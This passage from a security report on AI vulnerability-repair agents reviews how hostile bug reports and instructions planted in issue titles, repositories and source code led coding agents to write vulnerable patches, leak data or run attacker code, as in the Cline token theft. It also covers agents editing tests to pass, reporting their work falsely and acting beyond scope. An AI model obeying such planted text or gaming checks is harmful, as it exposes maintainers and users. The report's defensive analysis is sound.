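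Even converted rates aren't comparable, because the studies used different bugs, weaknesses and models, and gave the attacker different amounts of help. Reruns show how much these differences matter. Przymus and colleagues' method usually worked in their own test, but when Chen and colleagues adapted it for a different test, it made only 1% to 7% of patches vulnerable, mainly because nothing called the harmful code. Peng and colleagues' attack never succeeded when Chen and colleagues tried it with a command injection weakness against mini-SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. SWExploit also did much worse when Trad and colleagues reran it.

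In each of these comparisons, the researchers' own attack beat the earlier ones. Newer attacks may be better, but a method also tends to do best on the test its inventors designed it for. Tidegate would learn more by running several kinds of hostile report against its own agent than by choosing the most alarming published figure.

### What is known about newer models

Claude Opus 4.5 is the strongest repair model in the four studies. Trad and colleagues ran it on 206 of their reports, and 85.4% led to a patch that passed the tests but contained the weakness. They conclude that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more closely. Peng and colleagues make a similar argument.

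The Opus result doesn't support that conclusion. Trad and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 on the 206 reports that had fooled all three weaker models, so the attack success rate against those models was 100% by construction. Opus 4.5 resisted some of these attacks, but the rate against it on the full set could be anywhere from 23%, if it resisted all of the remaining 544 reports, to 96%, if it accepted them all.

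There is better evidence that a model's skill at repair helps the attacker. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with mini-SWE-agent, the share of patches with a weakness was similar for Gemini 2.0 Flash (73%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (79%). Claude Sonnet 4, the stronger model, was more dangerous because its patches passed the tests more often.

Results for late-2026 models cover injected instructions. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks from GitHub against Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model gave one response per attack and had only simulated tools. Four of the models never carried out an injected instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, did so in eight cases, mostly when acting as an agent that sorts new issues. Projects often choose small, fast models for this job because the agent has to run on every issue.

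The larger Claude models resisted the attack, but Sonnet 5.5 returned no answer in 16 of the 43 runs and Opus 5.5 returned none in 22. Returning no answer prevents the attack, yet a stranger who can make Tidegate's agent stop answering has still disrupted its work.

Attacks through source code have succeeded against recent models. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, demonstrated one in its *Exploit Brief* against the coding agents Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5). When a user asked the agent to check whether a third-party library was secure, instructions spread through the library's source code led the agent to run the attacker's code on the user's machine. The attack required the agents' standard automatic modes but no plugin or configuration file. The demonstration has no success rate, so it proves that the attack is possible but not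 how often it would work.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) compared several tasks in repositories with planted instructions. In all four combinations of agent and model, attacks succeeded most often, and the agent warned the user least often, when the task was to run the tests. A repair agent runs tests for every patch. Codex was the easiest to attack, with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant. GPT-5.4 was more resistant in another agent, OpenCode, than in Codex, so the software around the model also affects the result.

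None of the four bug-report studies tested the models that Nakibly and Babo used. A model that detects hidden commands may still rely on a false statement about what Tidegate is supposed to do, because the statement contains no command. Tidegate therefore can't treat good results on injected instructions as evidence that a new model also resists false statements.

### Whether a careful maintainer would reject the patches

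Most of these experiments stop before anyone decides whether to merge the patch, so their results arguably apply only to projects that merge patches without careful review. Two specialists who read Przymus and colleagues' bug reports thought a person could stop most of the attacks by looking more closely, but they found pointless maintenance, such as reversing security fixes, harder to spot.

The specialists, however, knew they were reviewing material for a study of attacks, and a maintainer with 30 open pull requests has no such warning. None of the four studies gave hostile patches to maintainers who did not know about the experiment, so the share that would get through ordinary review is unknown.

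Chen and colleagues argue that real patches are too long to check by hand, and give an average of 764 lines. This argument is weak for a project like Tidegate, where the right fix for a path check is a few lines and a maintainer can reject a patch of several hundred lines for its size alone. But a size limit won't stop every attack, because a hidden weakness may need only a short helper function and a reversal may only delete lines.

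The report also gives the reviewer a false explanation of the patch, which is a harder problem. Trad and colleagues studied 600 hostile requests that language models had wrongly classified as harmless despite having both the report and the patch. In 359 cases, the model had accepted the harmful code as part of an ordinary repair or feature. In another 161, it had looked for an open statement of bad intent and found none. Human reviewers may do better, but they read the same explanation and could make the same mistakes.

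Catching a harmful deletion also depends on what the reviewer remembers about the code. Tidegate's maintainer wrote the path check last month and would notice a patch that deleted it. A new volunteer reviewing a patch that deletes a ten-year-old check might not know the check was a security fix, because the pull request shows the deleted lines but not why someone added them.

Careful review would therefore lower the published success rates by an unknown amount, probably less for reversals than for requests to leak secrets. It can't recover time already spent on a pointless report. It also comes too late if the harmful code runs during testing, before the maintainer opens the pull request.

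## Risks from system design: permissions, isolation and merging

A repair agent misled by a stranger can damage only what it can reach. Suppose a bug report leads Tidegate's agent to write a test that searches for credentials. The test finds nothing on a sealed machine that holds no credentials, but on the machine that publishes Tidegate's releases, it could give a stranger the publishing token before the maintainer has seen the patch. Limiting the agent's access also helps if the agent itself is the source of the harm. In 2026, several laboratories reported agents acting on outside systems beyond their assigned scope, as in The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

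Known flaws in AI software suggest how severe the damage can be. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 41 vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit only through something a language model writes or does. Of these, 51.2% were rated critical, the highest severity level. In 20 of the 41, the surrounding program ran code or expressions that the model had written, as repair systems routinely do.

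Restrictions also make repair harder. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes how the company runs agents inside its automation service, calls this a fundamental trade-off between security and usefulness. It gives no figures, so a project has to estimate how much restrictions would hinder repair from what its own repairs need.

### How an issue title exposed Cline's publishing token

On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI coding tool, on npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of the incident, reports that Cline had added an automated job in December 2025 in which a Claude model sorted new GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the model could run shell commands. An attacker could therefore put instructions in an issue's title and have the model run code on the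 machine that handled the job.

The issue-sorting job could read Cline's code and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code and had no publishing token. However, it shared a cache, a store of files kept from earlier runs, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who controlled the issue-sorting job could replace files in the cache. The nightly job would then load those files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing secrets. Khan points out in *Clinejection* that npm and the two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension gave credentials for test versions the same power as those for finished releases.

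Khan, who discovered the flaw, reported it privately on 1 January. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Cline ignored his last email on 7 February. He published his findings two days later, and Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong npm token. A management page then showed no active tokens, so nobody noticed the mistake. Eight days later, someone used the surviving token to publish the unauthorised version.

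That version stayed available for about eight hours. It differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, since automated build systems also download packages. Rizwan rates the harm as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software. But the attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware instead.

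How the attacker obtained the token is less certain than the other steps. Rizwan describes the route through the cache as something an attacker could do, but according to the account LWN quotes, the attacker did obtain the token through an issue title.

Cline removed the issue-sorting job and stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and its staff now check that an old credential has stopped working instead of relying on a management page. Any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell. Tidegate can copy all of these fixes except the last, because a repair agent has to run code to reproduce a fault.

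### Untrusted text, secrets and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the untrusted text as a single sequence of tokens, and it can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow. An attacker can therefore write text that instructs the agent to fetch a secret and send it to an outside address. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this theft.

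Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. An agent may have at most two of the three properties in one session, unless a person supervises it. The rule widens "private data" to include sensitive systems, and "sending data out" to include changing anything outside the agent.

Cline's two jobs show why a project can't apply the rule to each job separately. The table counts only the publishing credentials as secrets.

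| Job | Reads strangers' text | Can reach the secrets | Can send data out or change things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting issues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Publishing nightly versions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both, joined by the shared cache | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each job had two of the properties, but the cache let text that entered one job affect the other. Tidegate should therefore count the properties across any jobs connected through a cache, a stored file or a branch.

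Private data can be as valuable to an attacker as a credential. *GitLost* (Levi) describes a test in which researchers at Noma Security posted an issue in a public repository and got GitHub's agent to leak data from the same organisation's private repositories. The agent only needed permission to read those repositories. A project can leak an undisclosed vulnerability report this way even if it removes every password from the agent's machine.

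Tidegate's agent has to read text from strangers, because its job is to read bug reports. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that shows the agent only approved content. That might suit a company whose own staff file most of the reports, but it would hide most of the reports Tidegate receives. Tidegate can still use a related setting that limits the agent to named repositories, since its repairs rarely need any others.

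For public bugs, Tidegate should give the agent no access to sensitive data, including credentials and private reports. The agent's patch and comments end up in a public pull request, so it could leak data through them even if its machine has no network connection.

An agent working from a private vulnerability report has to read the secret material, so Tidegate should prevent the agent from sending it out. Because the job already uses a local model, it can run on a machine with no outside connection and leave its patch in a private copy of the repository. The maintainer then decides what to publish.

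Removing one of the three links doesn't prevent every kind of harm. For example, an agent without access to secrets can still write a vulnerable patch. Meta warns that its rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes or floods of spam, and that it can fail if a person confirms a warning without reading it.

### Where the code runs

The agent has to build Tidegate, replay the exploit and run the tests. Harmful code from a report or a third-party package can run for the first time during these steps.

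| Where the code runs | Advantage | Risk | Cost to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer's own computer | Every tool is already installed | The code can read the maintainer's files and use their logins | None |
| Ordinary CI job | Same set-up as the project's usual tests | All programs in the job can reach the same secrets | Little |
| Container without special rights | Quick to start and discard | It shares the host's operating system kernel, so a kernel flaw may let code escape | Faults that need special rights or hardware may not reproduce |
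| Virtual machine, discarded after each run | It has its own kernel | Code can escape only through a flaw in the virtualisation software | Slower to start, and hardware faults may not reproduce |

Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration of the risk in the first row. Mozilla's researchers prepared a repository with ordinary-looking setup instructions. When a coding agent followed them, one package failed and output a command to fix the problem. The agent ran the command, which opened a connection to the researchers' server and gave them control of the computer with all the developer's rights.

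GitHub runs the agent in a container inside a virtual machine. The agent can read the machine's files but not change them, and GitHub hides selected folders by placing empty ones over them. The machine's compilers and other tools remain available, so the agent can build most projects without anyone having to reinstall those tools.

Tidegate's upload flaw needs only a file system and a web server, so the project would lose little by using a new virtual machine for each run. The machine should also have limits on processor time, memory and disk space, as Przymus and colleagues recommend. Without them, a flaw in archive code could fill the disk. Nothing on the machine should carry over to the next run, even though starting without a cache makes each run slower.

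### Network access

With an open network connection, the agent can install packages, read documentation and reproduce faults that involve other servers, but it can also download harmful code. In the Mozilla demonstration, the repository contained no malicious code for a reviewer or static analysis to find, because the suggested command fetched it during the run.

A list of permitted addresses reduces this risk. GitHub uses one by default for its Copilot agent, which can reach GitHub and a recommended set of addresses for downloading dependencies. If the firewall blocks a request, the pull request carries a warning, so the maintainer learns that the agent tried to reach an address outside the list. The list doesn't rule out leaks, because some permitted sites, including GitHub, accept uploads. *Under the hood* notes that a manipulated agent could hide secrets in a public GitHub issue or comment.

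Blocking all network access is safer, but Shi and colleagues' results suggest that a fault that needs outgoing traffic may no longer reproduce. The agent also can't install a new package or look up how one works.

Tidegate can avoid most of these drawbacks by reordering the steps. A script downloads pinned versions of the dependencies before the stranger's text or any private report is on the machine, then closes the network. The agent receives the report only after the network is closed. A simulated server on the same machine can stand in for outside services. For public bugs, one connection has to stay open because the hosted model is on another company's servers. If a repair needs a new package, the maintainer adds it by hand and restarts the job.

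### Which credentials are within reach

The simplest way to let an agent push code or call a hosted model is to put the necessary credentials on its machine. According to GitHub, an ordinary GitHub job keeps these credentials in settings and files that every program on the machine can read. Those programs include any test the agent has just written.

Czarniak recommends tokens that expire quickly and work only for the repository and branch under repair, and a separate identity for each agent, traceable to a responsible person. Someone who stole such a token could interfere with one branch for a short time but couldn't reach other projects. The Cline case shows that the limits must actually restrict access, since the nightly credentials could do everything the production ones could.

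The strictest option is to keep every credential off the agent's machine. GitHub's agent sends its model requests to a proxy, a separate program that adds the key and passes them on, and another separate program holds the credentials for outside tools. A manipulated agent can still misuse these programs while it runs, for example by making expensive requests, but it can't steal a key to use later. How much this option limits repair depends on the project. An agent with no credentials can't test code against a live payment service or install packages from a private index, unless someone sets up a proxy for that too. Tidegate needs neither, so it should choose this option.

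Attackers can also steal secrets from CI/CD systems without relying on an AI agent, as one did in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026), the attacker, who had stolen GitHub credentials, used 4,837 accounts to open trial pull requests in 61,764 repositories. Malware then ran in more than 1,800 repositories and sent out secrets, including keys for cloud services. The attacker also changed some cloud accounts so that jobs in a compromised repository could still sign in after the owners had replaced every token. A project that replaces long-lived tokens with short-lived ones therefore also has to check which jobs its other services allow to sign in.

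### Whether the agent may edit tests and build files

A repair agent that can edit the tests can make a bad patch pass by deleting a failing test, weakening it, or changing the build settings so that the test never runs. The tests can't catch this tampering because the patch has changed them. Przymus and colleagues note that attackers may target test files and the CI configuration directly.

Blocking all such edits would also block some correct fixes. A good security fix includes a regression test, and sometimes an existing test requires the faulty behaviour. For example, if one of Tidegate's tests passed only if an archive entry landed outside the upload folder, no correct patch could pass until someone changed that test. Some fixes only upgrade a dependency, which the agent does by editing a build file.

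Tidegate can treat the files differently according to what they control:

- The agent may add new test files, which run only in the isolated environment until the maintainer has read them.
- It may propose changes to existing tests and dependency versions, but these go into a separate commit that the maintainer approves on its own.
- It may not change the files that define CI/CD jobs, or any file that the test runner loads automatically.

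Before the final check, a script copies the patched source code to a new machine and restores the tests and build files from the main branch. If the patch needs an approved change to a test, the script uses the approved version. The agent's work on the first machine then can't affect the result on the second, except through the patch. The patch still runs alongside the tests, so it could in principle detect them and work correctly only while they run. These rules slow repairs somewhat, and the agent can't complete a repair alone if an old test is wrong.

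### Who can merge and release

An agent that merges its own patches fixes flaws fastest, which matters if attackers are already exploiting them. But this makes the tests the last check before release, so many projects let the agent open a pull request but not merge it. GitHub restricts its Copilot agent to one branch and doesn't let it mark its pull requests as ready for review, approve them or merge them.

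GitHub Agentic Workflows, a separate GitHub product, is stricter still. The agent can read the repository but can only propose changes. Once it stops, fixed programs check the type and number of proposals, for example allowing no more than three pull requests in one run. They also remove secrets and can strip out web addresses. GitHub says a separate job with limited permissions then applies what remains. The agent can write patches just as well under this design, but it can't read the pull request's test results and correct its work in the same run. This matters little for Tidegate because its agent can run the tests before it stops.

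Automatic merging would save the time that a maintainer's approval takes, but it is also vulnerable to forged check results. In the November attack, the attacker used stolen credentials to forge passing results and get past the rules that protect important branches. Tidegate should accept results only from its own checking service and also require a person's approval.

Merging and publishing also need separate approvals. In Tidegate's first design, a merge automatically triggers a release. In the November attack, a trigger like this released a PHP package containing the malware before anyone intervened. If the maintainer starts each release by hand, they can review the code again first, and the publishing job can run on a new machine that has never executed an unreviewed patch. This delays urgent fixes by a few minutes.

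### What to log, and where

The agent's description of its work is useful for debugging but weak as evidence, because a misled agent may describe its work wrongly. GitHub instead records activity at each trust boundary. Its firewall logs the addresses that the agent contacts, the proxy logs requests to the model, and the programs that host the tools log each use. An investigator can start with any mismatch between these logs and the agent's description.

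Tidegate should copy each log entry as it appears to storage where neither the agent nor the project's GitHub accounts can delete it. In the November attack, the attacker reversed the malicious change within a minute, then deleted the job and its logs. According to Help Net Security, the only trace was often a missing number in the list of runs.

Przymus and colleagues also suggest watching the logs for unusual use, such as repeated requests from unknown accounts, high spending on trivial bugs, or patches that keep failing their checks. Logging doesn't reduce the agent's ability to repair code, but it can't undo a leak. It also creates another copy of every private report, so only people allowed to read the reports should have access to the logs.

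### Provenance records for generated patches

A provenance record is a short, permanent statement of where one patch came from, whereas a log records what happened during a run. Tidegate keeps the provenance record with the code for years. It includes the origin and check results that Przymus and colleagues recommend recording, plus a few details that become important after something has gone wrong.

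| Entry | What Tidegate records | How it helps later |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Its number, its author's account and a checksum of the text that the agent read | Shows whether someone edited the report afterwards |
| Agent and model | Version of each, and a checksum of the weights if the model is local | Finds every patch that a faulty or tampered model wrote |
| Code | The commit that the agent started from, and the patch itself | Shows whether someone changed the patch between the checks and the merge |
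| Checks | The version of the tests, each exploit replayed, and the result of every check | Separates a check that passed from one that never ran |
| People | Who started the repair, who approved it and when | Identifies the person who can explain the decision |

The script that runs the checks should write this record, because the agent could enter a false result. The script should also sign the record so that later changes are detectable. If a finder reports that Tidegate's downloaded model contains a planted weakness, the maintainer can search these records for the checksum of the model's weights to find the patches that need another review.

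The record covers a patch up to the merge, but users install a package built afterwards. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for documenting and protecting that later step. Its first build level requires a record of how the package was built. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign that record. The third also requires the service to prevent builds from influencing one another and to keep its signing key away from the commands a build runs. Czarniak recommends working towards the third level, with short-lived build machines.

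Sigstore is a set of free tools that let a project sign packages without a traditional long-lived key, a file it would have to protect for years. The CI/CD job proves its identity, receives a certificate that expires within minutes, and signs the package. A public log records the signature, so anyone can look for signatures that the project didn't make.

Cline's releases now carry a signed statement that links each version to a commit and a build job. A thief with only an npm token couldn't produce a valid statement for that job, so an installer that required one would have rejected the unauthorised version. However, an attacker who used the shared cache to run code inside the nightly job might have published a malicious package with a valid statement. SLSA's third level addresses this by requiring that no build can plant false files in a cache that another build uses.

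SLSA and Sigstore let users verify who built a package and from what code, but not whether the code is safe. If Tidegate's maintainer approves a patch that reopens the upload flaw, the release will still carry a valid signature and an accurate record. Sigstore's public log is also a risk for privately reported vulnerabilities, because an entry made during the repair could reveal that a security fix is coming. Tidegate should keep records made during the repair private and sign through the public log only when it publishes the release.

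## Faulty patches without an attacker, and the tests that catch them

Tight permissions and a sealed machine limit the damage a misled agent can do, but they don't make its patches correct. Even with an honest report and an untampered model, the agent can write a patch that leaves users exposed. In several tests from 2025 and 2026, about a fifth to a half of the patches that stopped the reported exploit were still wrong.

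### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | Example at Tidegate | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit path stays open | The patch checks entry names in ZIP files, but the code for TAR files has the same flaw | *Closes* |
| The symptom stops but the cause remains | The patch rejects the file name used in the PoC but never checks where a path leads | *Closes*, and sometimes *Preserves* |
| Behaviour changes | The patch rejects every archive that contains a link, including harmless ones | *Preserves* |
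| A new weakness appears | The patch unpacks into a temporary folder that other programs on the server can alter | *Clean* |
| The model repeats a remembered fix | The patch copies another library's old fix, which doesn't suit Tidegate's code | Any of the three, or none |

A patch that only suppresses a symptom may block every exploit known when it is merged. It fails later, when someone reaches the cause by another route, or it leaves the program giving wrong results without crashing. A remembered fix may be correct, but a model that recalls old fixes will score well on public vulnerabilities and may do much worse on Tidegate's next private report, where it has nothing to recall.

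People write faulty patches too. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% failing to fix the flaw fully and 5% introducing a new one. This is only a rough human baseline, because the studies of agents looked at different patches.

### How a patch stopped a crash in mruby and left the flaw

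The vulnerability CVE-2022-1276 in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, shows how a symptom can disappear while its cause remains. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the flaw through mruby's compiler and virtual machine. The compiler turns Ruby code into bytecode, a compact list of instructions, which the virtual machine then runs. The two have to agree on how to pass arguments, the values that a program hands to a function.

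1. If a call has 14 arguments or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own slot. If there are 15 or more, it packs them all into an array and puts the array in a single slot.
2. In one kind of assignment, a keyword argument and the assigned value take up two extra slots, so the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments. A later check used 14 by mistake.
3. An assignment with 13 ordinary arguments therefore reached the virtual machine as 15 loose values.
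4. The virtual machine counted 15, assumed that the compiler had packed them, and treated the first value as the address of an array. It then read memory outside the array's bounds.

AddressSanitizer reported the crash in the virtual machine. As with the WASM3 flaw, the faulty code had already finished running, so it wasn't in the stack trace. mruby's developers corrected the compiler's check. An agent instead made the virtual machine check that the first value was an array before unpacking it.

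The agent's patch stopped the PoC, but the compiler still failed to pack the arguments. Other routines in the virtual machine read arguments without the new check, so a similar assignment to part of an array still caused an out-of-bounds read. If the first argument was itself an array, it passed the new check, and the virtual machine treated that array's contents as the whole argument list. The program then computed a wrong result without any warning.

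Agents often patch code near the crash. Shen and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, an earlier benchmark of 300 C and C++ vulnerabilities, and 81% of its patches changed a function in the crash report's stack trace. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed the flaw outside those functions, yet 64% of the agent's patches for these tasks changed a function in the trace and stopped the PoC. Some of these patches may be valid alternative repairs, so the 64% isn't an error rate.

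### Six complex vulnerabilities

The mruby fix needed a change in only one place. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose six vulnerabilities whose official fixes changed several files, functions or code paths. The flaws were in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the message broker ActiveMQ, the mail server Exim, the Spring AI framework and Google's Gemini CLI. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models had probably not seen the fixes in training.

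GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each worked under three set-ups: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a validator, and free exploration. Nine prompts per vulnerability and 20 tries at each combination produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 runs in which the model had looked for the official fix, leaving 6,080.

1Password, which runs the laboratory behind the study, had expected more than 67% of the patches to succeed. Only 26.0% closed every known exploit path without changing other behaviour. The 20.1% mentioned earlier closed the vulnerability but changed unrelated behaviour, and the remaining 53.9% left it open, added a new one, or both. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post about the study, the original paper said 4.5% of patches added a new vulnerability. By subtraction, about 49% left the flaw open without adding another.

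More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability were fragile, because they blocked the known way to a dangerous operation without removing the operation. The Spring AI flaw, for example, let user input reach a component that evaluates text as code. Both models often neutralised selected characters in the input, but a sound fix would replace the component with a restricted one.

When the prompt misstated the cause or the direction of the fix, 15% of patches succeeded. 1Password puts the success rate with correct advice at 31%, but flyingpenguin quotes 65.0% from the paper, against 15.2% for wrong advice. 1Password updated the paper in October 2026, so the two higher figures may come from different versions, or they may cover different prompts. On either figure, wrong advice at least halved the success rate, so a well-meaning finder who misdiagnoses a flaw can mislead the agent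 just as a hostile report can. Tidegate could have its agent reproduce the fault and identify the cause before it reads the finder's diagnosis.

We can't predict from the 26% how often Tidegate's agent would succeed. Six vulnerabilities are a small sample, and the researchers picked hard ones, while Tidegate's path check needs only a few lines of code. After publication, critics also told 1Password that its cost limits and default settings may have limited the models' performance.

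The grading is another weakness. The model that wrote each patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model graded it too, and the study averaged the two grades. According to flyingpenguin, these grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. The graders were told to treat the official Linux fix as correct, but it contained an off-by-one error, which the maintainers corrected in the next commit. Of 783 patches for the Linux flaw, 248 repeated the error, and the graders caught the error in 24 of them.

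flyingpenguin concludes that the published figures are false, but the errors it documents mostly made the models look better than they were. Adding the 224 missed patches would raise the rate of new vulnerabilities from 4.5% to about 8%, assuming that none of them already counted for some other new flaw. The true rate of complete fixes may also be below 26%, although a grader that disagrees with people a third of the time could have rejected some good patches too. 1Password sells security products and launched its laboratory with this paper, so it had a commercial reason to want a striking result. It has also released all the patches and its tools, so other researchers can grade them again.

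### New vulnerabilities in ordinary bug fixes

Tidegate's agent also fixes ordinary bugs, and those patches can add a vulnerability to code that had none. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for such cases in patches for more than 20,000 GitHub issues from SWE-bench. They ran the static analysers CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit on each changed file before and after the patch. If at least two analysers raised new warnings in the same file, a researcher read the code and discarded the false alarms.

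Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities, about 11 times as many as the 12 that the projects' developers introduced on the same issues. Both rates are still low, at roughly one vulnerability per 155 issues for the model and one per 1,750 for the developers. The real rates are probably higher, because the method drops any weakness that only one analyser detects.

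In the study, Llama received the files that the developers had changed and had to return each one in full. Rewriting a whole file gives a model more chances to alter something by accident, so an agent that makes small edits might do better.

Results for a newer model are too sparse to settle this. On the benchmark's test set of 2,294 issues, GPT-5.4 nano introduced three vulnerabilities and the developers introduced two. All four agents in the study introduced some. OpenHands, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, introduced the most, at 44, but 35 of these came from three issues. It resolved 29% of the test set, so ordinary tests may have rejected some of its vulnerable patches.

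For Tidegate, the most useful findings are that vulnerable patches tended to change more files, and that most of the vulnerabilities in Llama's patches came from bug reports that lacked a code example, a description of the expected behaviour or steps to reproduce the fault. These are associations, and harder bugs may explain some of them. But the maintainer can act on both with little effort, by asking for missing details before starting the agent and by taking more time to read patches that change many files.

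### What experts found in patches that passed

Static analysers recognise only some kinds of fault, so the best evidence comes from people who read the patches. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied a competition that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems that found and patched vulnerabilities without human help. For the final, the organisers prepared 63 vulnerabilities in C and Java projects.

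Zhang and colleagues also ran two simpler agents on those vulnerabilities, both with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gave them the exploits and crash reports. Two experts checked each patch that compiled, stopped the exploit and passed the functional tests. Among the patches that passed these automatic checks, 20 of 53 from the coding agent Claude Code were wrong, as were 26 of 57 from a minimal agent called MultiRetrieval. Among the more accurate finalists, 16% to 21% of patches were wrong.

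The experts found every kind of fault that Tidegate's three patch conditions cover. Agents often stopped endless loops by limiting the number of repetitions, without fixing the cause. In the Mongoose networking library, the crash reports listed source files that the compiler didn't use, so the agents patched those files instead of the one that was compiled. A patch to shadowsocks, a proxy program, added a statement that made part of the encoding code unreachable.

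A patch to Commons Compress, a Java library for archives, had a flaw closely resembling Tidegate's. It converted relative links to absolute paths during unpacking, when it should only have checked where the links led. The patch blocked the exploit, but links in a legitimate archive would break as soon as a user moved the unpacked folder.

Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. In early 2026, Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reported new runs on the same 63 vulnerabilities. The best agents patched about 45 correctly, up from 33 for Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 80% of their patches were semantically correct, up from about 62%. Team Atlanta ran each configuration only once. The organisers have also been publishing the challenges, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

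### Fixes that a model may remember

Shen and colleagues built a measure called DiffBLEU to estimate how often agents reproduce old fixes. It compares an agent's patch with the one the developers wrote:

*DiffBLEU = 0.3 B + 0.3 B_w + 0.2 M_s + 0.2 M_d*

*B* measures how closely the two patches' token sequences match, and *B_w* does the same with extra weight on the programming language's keywords. *M_s* compares the structure of the surrounding code, and *M_d* compares how data moves through it. The measure ignores comments and keeps added lines separate from deleted ones.

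A patch that scores above 0.75 counts as memorised. Three researchers labelled a separate sample of 100 patches to test this threshold. Every patch above it closely resembled the developers' fix, as did 1.1% of those below it.

On SEC-bench, an average of 25% of agents' patches scored above 0.75. The share was only 11% when the same models worked without tools and saw just the vulnerable code. Shen and colleagues suspect that the extra context an agent gathers helps the model recall the fix.

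A high score doesn't prove that the model remembered the fix, because a missing bounds check may have only one sensible repair, and an agent that understands the code better is more likely to find it. To rule out recall, the researchers moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same projects and rewrote the code around them. The share of patches above the threshold then fell to between 0% and 1.4%. But the new tasks were also harder, and about 40% of the patches changed entirely different places from the correct fix, so difficulty may account for part of the drop.

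Some agents look up existing fixes. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests at Northwestern University in which one agent downloaded the official fix within its first four actions. Another searched the project's history and copied an earlier related fix almost line for line. A human developer might sensibly do the same, and Tidegate's agent should be free to read the project's history. But when choosing a model, Tidegate should test each candidate on vulnerabilities whose fixes it can't look up or reproduce from its training data.

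### How much a single PoC hides

Lbath and colleagues report that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80% of the real vulnerabilities in one benchmark, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81% to 84%. The models may be about equally good, or the test may be too easy to show which is better.

Shen and colleagues built the PatchBench benchmark to separate such agents. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. In each task, the correct fix is outside the functions listed in the crash report, so an agent can't find the right place by following the list. The researchers also corrected the reference fixes by hand, because some of the developers' patches missed the cause or included unrelated changes.

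An agent solves a task only if the patched program no longer crashes on any known crashing input and behaves like the reference version on legitimate inputs. The table shows five of the 11 agents.

| Agent and model | Stops the original PoC | Stops all crashing inputs | Solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
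| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (the competition winner), both models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Across all 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original PoC but only 45.3% solved the task. Checking the PoC alone would have inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83. It would also have hidden the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which, when both ran in OpenHands, were two points apart on stopping the PoC but 16 points apart on solving the task.

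Codex stopped the PoC in 207 tasks, stopped every crashing input in 174, and solved 126. A project that replayed only the PoC would have mistaken the 81 patches that stopped it without solving the task for successes. In 41 of those, Codex added a narrow check near the crash, as in mruby. Other agents' failures were cruder. Buttercup, another system from the DARPA competition, stopped an overflow in the network tool nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that read details of encrypted connections.

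Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's result only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and there were 67 tasks that no agent solved.

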